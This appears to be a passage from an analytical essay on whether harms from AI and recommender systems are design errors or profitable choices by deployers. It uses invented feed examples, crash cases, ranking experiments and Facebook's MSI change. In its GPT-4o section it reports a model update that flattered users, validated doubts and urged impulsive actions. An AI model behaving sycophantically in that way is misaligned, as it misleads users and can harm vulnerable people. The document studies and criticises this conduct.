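An appendix to the paper analyses how quickly outcomes would improve if the deployer's estimate moved slightly towards the truth. If the functions are smooth and concave, as in this example, the rate of improvement grows at least in proportion to the square of the slope of B at the deployer's chosen settings. Better information therefore helps most where the deployer has gone furthest wrong. The shortfall in the navigation example follows the same pattern. If the residents lost only s instead of 2s, the slope of B at s = ½ would be half as steep, and ΔB would be −0.0625, a quarter of its original value.

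So far, the deployer would have acted on the truth if it had known it. Now suppose the navigation company knows exactly what the residents lose and doesn't care. It sets s = 1, and B falls to −2, far lower than any value the well-meaning company caused. Yet ΔB is zero, because better knowledge would not change the company's choice.

Kulynych and colleagues say that some deployers are uncooperative or even adversarial, but they do not derive this from the model. In their notation, an unwilling deployer is one whose λ is 1. The mathematics explains why good intentions may not be enough, but not what happens when a deployer lacks them.

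### An invented example of an unwilling deployer

A small example can fill this gap. A company's feed gives engagement a weight w between 0 and 1. The functions and numbers are invented:

profit = 10w − 5w²

harm to others = 4w²

Profit and harm are measured in the same units, say millions of dollars. As w increases, profit rises more and more slowly until it peaks at w = 1, while harm grows faster and faster.

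A company that bears none of the harm sets w = 1, earns 5 and causes harm of 4. The best weight for society maximises profit minus harm, 10w − 9w². The slope of this function, 10 − 18w, is zero at w = 5/9, where profit is 4.01 and harm is 1.23. At that weight, the company would give up about a fifth of its profit, and the harm would fall by more than two thirds.

Suppose engineers offer the company a filter that halves the harm at any weight. At w = 1, the filter would spare other people harm worth 2. The company gains nothing from this reduction, so it refuses the filter at any positive cost.

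If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would choose w = 5/9 without being told to. The filter would reduce the harm to 2w² and raise the best weight to 5/7. The company's profit after paying for the harm would rise from 2.78 to 3.57, so it would buy the filter at any price below 0.79. If it had to pay for only half the harm, and no filter existed, it would also choose 5/7, but the harm would be 2.04.

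| What the company pays for | Weight w | Profit before payments | Harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harm | 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the harm | 5/7 | 4.59 | 2.04 | 2.55 |
| All the harm | 5/9 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 2.78 |
| All the harm, with the filter | 5/7 | 4.59 | 1.02 | 3.57 |

The last row leaves out the cost of the filter. It also shows that a company may use a safety measure partly to take more risk. With the filter installed, the company turns the weight on engagement back up from 5/9 to 5/7, so the harm falls from 1.23 to 1.02 instead of halving. Society still gains, because the company pays for the harm that remains and would not raise the weight unless the extra profit were larger than the extra harm.

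The company refuses the filter outright because it pays for none of the harm and cares only about profit. The example also supports the objection to premise 3. If the company lowered w from 1 to 0.9, it would lose 0.05, or 1% of its profit, and the harm would fall by 0.76, or 19%. Even a slight concern for others, or a slight fear of bad publicity, would be enough to justify that change. Further reductions cost the company more and prevent less harm. Going from 0.6 to 0.5 would cost it 0.45 and reduce harm by only 0.44.

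Kasy and Abebe propose a way to work backwards from a decision to the interests it serves. They look for the "welfare weights", or the importance given to each person's gains and losses, that would make the decision the best one. In this example, suppose the company treats each dollar of harm to others as a loss of k dollars to itself. Its best choice is then

w = 5 / (5 + 4k)

If the company chooses a weight of 1, k must be 0, and if it chooses 5/9, k must be 1. From a weight of 0.8, an observer could infer that the company valued a dollar of other people's harm at about 31 cents. Outsiders rarely know the profit and harm functions they would need to do this for a real feed. Kasy and Abebe treat the weights as a measure of power, because whoever controls the data and the algorithm picks the objective.

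The example suits harms like traffic better than harms like low wages. If drivers lose exactly what the company gains, profit minus harm is the same at every setting, so no value of w is best for society by that measure. The argument for higher pay then has to be about who should have the money.

### Adoption and effectiveness

The filter halves the harm at any given weight, whoever pays for that harm, but who pays affects whether the company wants to use it. The incentive argument is therefore about whether deployers adopt design measures, not whether the measures work once adopted. A new ranking method can test well without refuting the argument, and a company's refusal to use the method is not evidence that it doesn't work. Design research can still be useful if the argument is right. In the table, making the company pay for all the harm raises profit minus harm to 2.78 without the filter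 and to 3.57 with it, before the filter's cost.

In *Predictive Optimisation Systems Do Not Work, and They Infringe Rights*, Tafani (2023) makes the much stronger claim that the flaws of systems that predict what individuals will do "cannot be prevented by technical interventions", because nobody can predict individual lives in this way. These systems are used in areas such as pre-trial risk assessment, recruitment and social services. She also thinks companies choose to let others bear the social harms, since transparent systems would cost more and could not be sold as predicting the future.

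Tafani's point about costs fits the incentive argument, but her point about flaws goes further. If these systems cannot work, even a company that had to pay for all the harm would find no filter worth buying, and might do best to withdraw the system. Evidence that a technical fix had succeeded would count against her point about flaws, but the incentive argument could still be right, because the company would still have to decide whether to use the fix.

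## How to tell a design error from a profitable harm

Whether a company will adopt a fix depends partly on whether it sees the harm as a mistake. Outsiders can observe the harm, but they usually have to guess what the company wanted. Korinek and Balwit (2022) approach the problem in *Aligned with Whom* by asking whose goals a system serves.

A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to other people. It has social alignment if its goals take account of everyone it affects. In this usage, the operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so the term covers both the developer and the deployer.

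### One harmful feed, two operators

Korinek and Balwit divide the delegation of a task into three steps. The operator works out what it wants, conveys that goal to the system, and relies on the system to turn the goal into the right actions.

Direct alignment can fail at any of these steps. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed when it also increases political polarisation. The goal he gave the system was too narrow, because he cared about more than engagement. In another, Tim tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., and it wakes his boss instead of calling his brother, who is in his contacts as Jonathan. Tim knew what he wanted but did not convey it.

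Ted wants a résumé screener that is free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The system learns to use names, addresses and places of education that correlate with race, so its decisions are still biased. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of implementation. The harm falls on job applicants, not on Ted, but it is a failure of direct alignment because Ted wanted to avoid it.

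In another version of Mark's story, he finds out that his model has sharply increased polarisation and does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal he gave it but harmed other people.

The two Marks could be running identical code with identical effects. They differ only in what they want and in what they do when they learn of the harm, so an engineer could not tell which of them had built the model by inspecting it. Determining whether a harm was a design error therefore requires evidence about the deployer, not just about the system's behaviour.

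Social alignment poses its own difficulty because people often disagree about what a system should do. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially misaligned only if its choices contradict a ranking that society generally accepts. People may agree that outcome A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A system that picks B when A is available is then misaligned, but one that must choose between B and C is not, whichever it picks. Some profitable harms also meet this standard. A company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and society accepts that harm as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers.

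### Better direct alignment can increase harm

In the earlier invented example, a company's feed gives engagement a weight w, which yields a profit of 10w − 5w² and harm to others of 4w². The company wants w = 1. If a bug holds the weight at 0.7, the company earns 4.55 and causes harm of 1.96. When its engineers fix the bug, profit rises to 5 and harm to 4. The fix improves direct alignment but leaves society worse off, because profit minus harm falls from 2.59 to 1.

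Other bugs hurt everyone. If a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian, fixing its vision helps both the company and the pedestrian. Better direct alignment brings the outcome closer to what the operator wants, so its effect on other people depends on how far the operator's wishes conflict with their interests. Korinek and Balwit observe that a perfectly altruistic operator would need only direct alignment, but warn that such an operator would become a dictator if it misjudged what society wanted.

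Much of the research on reward hacking aims at direct alignment. A method that stops a feed from optimising for worthless clicks could help Mark in both versions of his story, but in the second it would help him run a more effective polarising feed.

### Four tests, and how each can mislead

To tell a design error from a profitable harm, an observer can check whether the deployer also lost from the harm, knew about it, acted once told, and would choose the same objective again with full information.

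When a system does not work, a loss to its deployer is good evidence of a design error. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas invested $62 million over five years in a tool built on IBM's Watson to advise on cancer treatment. Raji and Dobbe (2024) explain in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that health privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the programme closed before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, an outcome the hospital had no reason to want.

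But a deployer can also lose money on a gamble. A company that skips a safety check saves money unless something goes wrong. Its loss after an accident does not show that it had misunderstood the risk.

Whether a deployer knew about a harm is a poor test, because deployers can avoid finding out. Korinek and Balwit note that operators may be unaware of a harm and have too little incentive to look for it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a product does other people harm valued at 10, and that a fix would cost the company 3. The company would have to pay for the fix only if the harm came to light. Even if investigating were free, it would bring society as a whole an average gain of 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 2.1 but cost the company an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If the company doesn't investigate, it can truthfully say that it did not know.

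Even a plain error can last a long time in these conditions. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. Many of them lost hours although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. Nobody seems to have chosen this harm. It lasted because the people losing care could not examine the software and, despite their repeated complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it.

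A deployer's response when told of a harm is more informative, but it may be a response to pressure. Netflix faced a class action lawsuit after its contest to improve recommendations exposed subscribers' viewing records. Raji and Dobbe point out that American law protects video records unusually well, and they doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise without that protection. Inaction is also ambiguous, because a deployer may not believe the evidence, or may have tried to fix the problem and found it difficult, as Niantic did with Pokémon Go.

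The last test, whether the deployer would choose the same objective again with full information, comes closest to capturing the difference between the two Marks. It is also the hardest to apply, because any company in a scandal will say it would have acted differently. How the company acts when it next faces a similar choice is better evidence. Even then, "the company" may be several groups who disagree.

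Starbucks used an algorithm to schedule shifts according to how many customers it expected. Workers' shifts kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann thinks Starbucks probably did not mean to cause hardship, and classes the harm as unintentional. But the algorithm saved money, as the company wanted. If Starbucks would have used it anyway, knowing what it did to workers, then by this test the harm was a failure of social alignment, even though nobody intended it.

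Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm between the two ends. Outsiders rarely know enough about how a company made its decisions to place a case on this spectrum, so she treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. She classified most of the 200 incidents in her random sample as unintentional, but because of this rule, the result cannot show how many deployers would have accepted the harm.

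### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

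OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The company trains the model on several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

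Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

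The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was not good enough, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On this account, the update was a design error. OpenAI had already written that it did not want sycophancy, so it knew its goal but conveyed it badly by using thumbs-up ratings, a poor proxy for good answers. It withdrew the update within days of users complaining.

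For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version, which neither of OpenAI's accounts reported. The rate at which people returned had by then become an important measure for the company. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

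Some people at OpenAI also already knew about the general risk. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This was a reason to be careful about treating more use as a sign of success, although it does not prove that heavy use caused the problems, since people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more.

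OpenAI's sycophantic update did well on returning users but hurt the company's reputation, so whether OpenAI lost from it depends on the measure. The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw it came from people who disliked the flattery, while people taken in by it had little reason to complain.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored is a harder case. After the April release, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The April version's sycophancy had surprised at least some of the people in charge, but by this point they knew of the problem and accepted some of it in return for those improvements. The March version also affected people for much longer than the April one, which was in use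 for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and the April version is unlikely to account for most of them.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal gives the people who design the next update a reason to prefer versions like the one that failed in April, although they could also pursue it without bringing the flattery back, for instance by making answers more useful.

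### Safety functions that nobody used

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Federal investigators found that the design had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk (Fortune, 2019).

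That was a design error of the kind Amodei and colleagues had in mind. However, the system did recognise 1.3 seconds before the impact that emergency braking was necessary. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking was disabled. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, engineers had turned it off because they feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars.

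Raji and Dobbe emphasise a third failure, Uber's poor oversight of its operators. The car's human operator was supposed to intervene but was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could check operators' behaviour after each trip, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that they rarely did and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe call this the official cause of the crash, which is a little too strong. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, the NTSB listed the problems with Uber's oversight as contributing factors, separately from the probable cause.

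The tests give different results for different parts of this crash. Uber did not want its car to hit anyone, and the crash harmed the company. Uber may not have known that its software would fail with a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. But Raji and Dobbe argue that safety measures matter so much because a car in public testing is *expected* to fail, and Uber knew it had turned off one of these measures. After the crash, the company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests the fix was technically feasible, but Uber made it only after a death and a federal investigation.

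Raji and Dobbe interpret a Tesla crash of May 2016 in the same way. A Model S running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit a truck near Williston, Florida, because the software did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The car neither braked nor warned the driver. He could have taken control, but he had come to rely too much on the system and did not react. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both crashes was how people engaged with a safety feature, not whether it worked.

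This fits Uber better than Tesla. The NTSB also found that Tesla's monitoring of the driver's hands on the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep him engaged. A feature meant to hold a driver's attention is badly designed if it doesn't, and a better design might help. Hoffmann describes a later federal investigation of driver-assistance crashes that supports this reading. In many of them, the system handed control back less than one second before impact, too late for any driver to use it.

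### When neither error nor ill intent explains the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think people who study AI risk focus too much on the last step before a harm. When people classify a harm as an accident or misuse, they tend to look for a careless engineer or a malicious user, one person who could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a third category, structural risk, for situations in which changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than to identify what set it off.

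Technology can change the situation people are in, as railways may have done before the First World War. On one interpretation, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely, which helped cause a war that few had intended, even though the trains worked as designed. Existing pressures can also affect how people build technology. Uber's engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more and better engineers might have helped, but argue that the pressures would also have had to change.

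An invented example shows how a structural harm differs from a profitable one. Two companies each run a feed, which they can make calm or provocative. If both feeds are calm, each company earns 5. If only one is provocative, its company earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both are provocative, each company earns 4. A company earns 2 more with a provocative feed whatever its rival does, so both choose provocative feeds and earn 4 instead of the 5 they would have earned with calm ones.

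Neither company has made an error or wants the result. Yet each would choose the same objective again with full information, so the last of the four tests would group them with the Mark who does not care. But the remedy is different, because a company that profits from a harm will resist a rule against it, whereas these two would both gain from a rule that bound them equally.

To recognise a structural harm, an observer must judge whether another company in the same position would have done the same thing. Competition can be too easy an excuse. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This shows that a company in the same market could have such a test three years before OpenAI's failed update, though not that Anthropic's models flattered people less. In the Uber case, too, somebody decided to turn off the brake, and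 a different manager might have refused.

### What mixed cases mean for the two views

Most of these cases combine error with incentive, sometimes within a single product. This happens because a company that selects designs by how much people use them will catch the errors that reduce use but may release those that increase it. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, and the version that flattered users stood out in A/B tests. If an error had made the model rude instead, users would have disliked it in the same tests, and OpenAI would probably never have released it.

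This weakens the accident view, since it means that a harm can start as a real mistake and still be released and kept because it serves the deployer's interests. Better design would then have to include tests for harms that the deployer's own measures reward, and give somebody the authority to act on the results. OpenAI promised both after April, saying that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

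The incentive argument also needs narrowing, because a deployer may fix a harm even when it is profitable. OpenAI took less than a week to withdraw a version that had done well on one of its most important measures. The argument is stronger as a claim about which errors a deployer will look for and how long the others will last. In Arkansas, for example, people who lost care had to go to court before anyone looked for the error.

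## What experiments show about changing what a system optimises

The accident view assumes that design measures work, and the incentive argument assumes that they cost the deployer money. Feeds are good for testing both assumptions because researchers can change them without the company's help. A browser extension can reorder the posts a platform sends before the user sees them. Researchers can then survey users and record how long they stay on the platform. They can't see the company's revenue, so they use time on the platform as a proxy.

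### Effects on hostility between parties

In their study of Twitter users' preferences, Milli and colleagues also asked about the tone of each tweet. The tweets selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the latest tweets from accounts the users followed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They were also more hostile to the users' political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made users feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

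Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's own views. Because nobody scrolled through this timeline, the study shows what a ranking by stated preferences might contain, but not how it would affect people or how much they would use it.

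In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's real feeds to study affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people in the opposing party. They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and classed the post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

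The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved hostile posts down one group's feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts to another group's feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds did not change.

The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, its feelings towards the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer, though the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06. The group that saw more hostile posts became 2.48 degrees cooler. Because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but this difference was gone by the survey after the experiment.

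*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Its 9,386 participants used the platforms on desktop computers. The first ranking promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the second also demoted insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, for example by showing a conservative supporting a Democratic politician. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets.

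Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. American polarisation has risen by around 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement. Only two of the rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own, the one that also demoted insults and the one that added news. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

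These effects are small. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarisation produced an average shift of 5.4 degrees. But most of those attempts were single encounters, and according to the review, their effects were unlikely to last or to be repeatable on a large scale. A platform, by contrast, can apply a ranking to all its users for as long as it likes.

Some changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds had no effect on polarisation in earlier experiments that researchers ran with the platforms' owner, Meta. The researchers reduced reshared posts, demoted sources that shared the user's politics, removed political ads or restored a chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that some of these changes were too diffuse to have an effect. A chronological feed, for example, doesn't optimise for engagement at all, but it still shows an insult first if that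 is the newest post.

### What the changes cost in use

Facebook's stronger demotion of bad posts reduced visits in 2020, but in a preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that showing users fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. This is weak evidence that engagement was unaffected, because the experiment was too small to distinguish a drop of more than a third in the repost rate from chance. The rate was 0.46% for users who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group.

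Press accounts of the published version do report some loss of engagement. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, users with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, though the overall drop was slight. ScienceBlog adds that these users engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

The preprint also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones and lose little engagement.

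In the larger experiment, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Time on X rose under four of the five rankings and fell under the one that chose posts for their appeal to both parties. If X's own ranking had maximised time, any other ranking should have reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business. For a platform that is not on the frontier, the incentive argument's third premise, that reducing harm has a cost, would be false.

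One reason to be careful with this result is that the extension worked only on desktop computers. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, so some of the change in time spent may come from people switching between devices. The extension also left advertisements where they were, so the study can't show whether advertisers would pay as much for space in a calmer feed. Finally, X may be trying to increase something other than time spent.

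Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. This was mainly due to the ranking that challenged stereotypes and the one that added news, and the news ranking had also reduced polarisation the most. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their views. A change that is good for politics can therefore make a feed mildly unpleasant to read, and a company could fairly count that against the change.

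Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compare their results with earlier research on drastic changes, such as switching to a chronological feed or deactivating Facebook. They put the resulting loss of use and engagement at around 20% to 50%. The chronological feed did not reduce polarisation, while demoting hostile posts did, with a far smaller loss of engagement. How much engagement a company would lose by making its system safer therefore depends a great deal on which change it considers.

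### Short-run losses and long-run retention

A company that expects to exist in five years should care whether its users stay, and the ranking that gets the most clicks this week may not be the one that keeps them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Cunningham and others, reports a common theme in workshop participants' observations about retention, which was that actions showing effort or intention are more valuable than quick reactions. For example, a long comment is more valuable than a short one, and following an author or bookmarking a post is a particularly good sign. A platform trying to keep its users would give these actions more weight in its scoring formula than one trying to maximise clicks.

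The paper's public example is YouTube, which in 2012 switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. The company reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

An invented example shows how much the time horizon can matter. A platform earns $1 a month from each user and keeps 95% of its users from one month to the next, so it can expect $20 in total from each user. A new ranking reduces monthly earnings to 98 cents but raises retention to 96%, which brings the total to $24.50. The new ranking earns less in the first two months and more from the third, and it has made up the shortfall by the sixth. A company that tested it for a month would reject a change that raises total earnings per user by nearly a quarter.

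Where a safer ranking has this effect, a selfish but patient deployer would adopt it, and the incentive argument fails. Experiments therefore need to last long enough for users to adjust. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that this takes about three months, and think their study was long enough to capture the lasting effect. But small changes in use over six months can't show how many people would still be on a platform after several years.

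Retention also still measures what the deployer wants. YouTube's change shows that optimising for a better proxy for long-run use can reduce clicks, but the account gives no evidence that the change made viewers better off. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o also brought more people back each day.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A design measure can also increase the harm it was meant to reduce. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. It ran the experiment from 29 April to 6 May 2022, with 10% of its users in the treatment group. Luo and colleagues analysed a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from the treatment group.

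The platform normally ranks videos by a score that depends on the user, the video and the context. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small constant, b, to the score of the reminders for users in the treatment group:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

This made a reminder more likely to appear. The platform removed each user's boost once they had received one. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one recommendation in 400. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still come across the videos without the boost.

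In the treatment group as a whole, use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. If the entire effect came from people who received a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93%. Total use stayed up by nearly 1% for six weeks after the campaign ended, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Two checks support the finding. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. did not change their behaviour, as expected if the boost was responsible. Users also did not watch more live streams, which the feed's ranking does not affect.

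Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. Suppose the system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos. It rarely recommends them, so it gets too little evidence to correct its estimate. The boost puts a celebrity video in her feed. When she watches it, the system updates its estimate of her tastes and recommends more videos of related kinds, even after the boost ends.

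The contents of people's feeds give this some support. During the campaign, videos about games, anime and celebrities made up a larger share of recommendations, and those about books and current affairs a smaller one. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans had already been seeing. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos, but this increase did not follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues take that as evidence against the rival explanation that the reminders simply advertised celebrity content.

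The explanation is less certain than the effect itself. Celebrity videos rose only from about 2.03% to 2.06% of recommendations, and game videos rose more. Shifts this small seem unlikely to explain such a large increase in late-night use. Luo and colleagues think the system also became better at choosing videos within each category, but they infer this from the higher rate of watching. They also predicted that the system would learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The reminders may instead have made people like the platform more in general, which Luo and colleagues consider unlikely but cannot rule out.

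Whatever the mechanism, the campaign failed to achieve its aim if late-night use is a good proxy for lost sleep, which nobody measured directly. A team that counted only the reminders it delivered would have judged the campaign a success, and a team that stopped measuring when the campaign ended would have missed most of the period in which use was higher. Luo and colleagues recommend judging such interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system.

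The campaign also left the system's objective unchanged. The platform changed the score of one kind of video, while the rest of the system still selected whatever would keep people watching. If forced exploration is the right explanation, the system used the reminders for that purpose too. The experiment did not test a limit on late-night recommendations, which would have restricted the objective directly, or the effect of keeping responses to the reminders out of the system's training data.

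The platform earns money from advertising, virtual gifts and sales commissions, all of which depend on use, so the failure was probably profitable. This does not mean that the company intended it. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such campaigns deliberately to learn what users like, but acknowledge that this is in tension with using them to improve well-being.

### Simulated networks

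An extension changes what scattered individuals see, but the people they follow keep posting as before. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, politicians and journalists might start writing different posts to suit it. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the benefits larger, but their experiment could not test it. Such experiments are also expensive. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people and spend over $400,000 on recruitment. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites such costs and platforms' growing restrictions on access as reasons to compare measures in a simulation before trying them on people.

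In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built an artificial network of language-model agents. Each agent had its own persona and could post, repost and follow others. Three familiar problems emerged: the agents formed echo chambers, a small elite received most of the attention, and politically extreme users had disproportionate influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six proposed changes on the network, including algorithms that promote posts with appeal across political divides and a design that hides engagement figures such as likes.

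A simulation like this can show that a few simple mechanisms are enough to produce a problem. If posting, reposting and following can create echo chambers on a minimal platform, a new scoring formula may leave part of the cause in place. Researchers can also change a rule for the whole simulated network at once and compare the result with an otherwise identical network, which outsiders can't do on Facebook or X.

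But the agents don't lose sleep or leave for a rival, so a simulation can't measure harm to people or lost revenue. Its results also depend on how the agents respond to a change, and agents that reproduce familiar problems won't necessarily respond as people would. A simulation of the sleep reminder would have shown late-night use falling if its agents had done as the celebrities asked.

### Effects and costs compared

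The table covers changes that platforms or researchers made to real feeds, and the timeline that Milli and colleagues built from users' ratings. The cost column shows changes in use because none of these studies measured profit.

| Study | Change | Effect on harm | Cost to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Rank by stated preferences | Less anger and hostility in the tweets | Not measured |
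| Piccardi and colleagues | Move hostile political posts down | Feelings towards the other party 2.11 degrees warmer | Not significant in the preprint; slightly lower use in press accounts of the published version |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Gap in feelings between parties 1.5 degrees smaller; slightly worse user experience | Per day: 22 seconds lost on Facebook and 12 on Reddit; 19 gained on X |
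| Experiments with Meta | Chronological feed | No effect on polarisation | Large loss of use |
| YouTube's 2012 change | Add watch time to clicks | Not reported | Fewer clicks at first, higher retention later |
| Luo and colleagues | Boost sleep reminders | Late-night use up 14.75% | None; total use up 2.18% |

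## What companies do when a safer design costs them money

Experiments on feeds can estimate how much less people would use a platform if the company changed its ranking, but they can't show whether the company would accept that loss. Evidence on that comes mostly from leaked documents, court exhibits and companies' own announcements, and in each case somebody chose what to make public. One of the fullest records concerns a change Facebook made to its news feed in 2018.

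### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. Metz, who saw internal documents for CNN Business, reported that the company quickly drew up a plan that December to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), then in charge of the news feed, publicly presented the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* as a way to help people interact with those they care about.

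*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes internal memos and training videos that show both concern for users' wellbeing and fear of losing them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends. Staff also feared that users who had stopped posting might eventually leave. An employee in a training video linked the two motives, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

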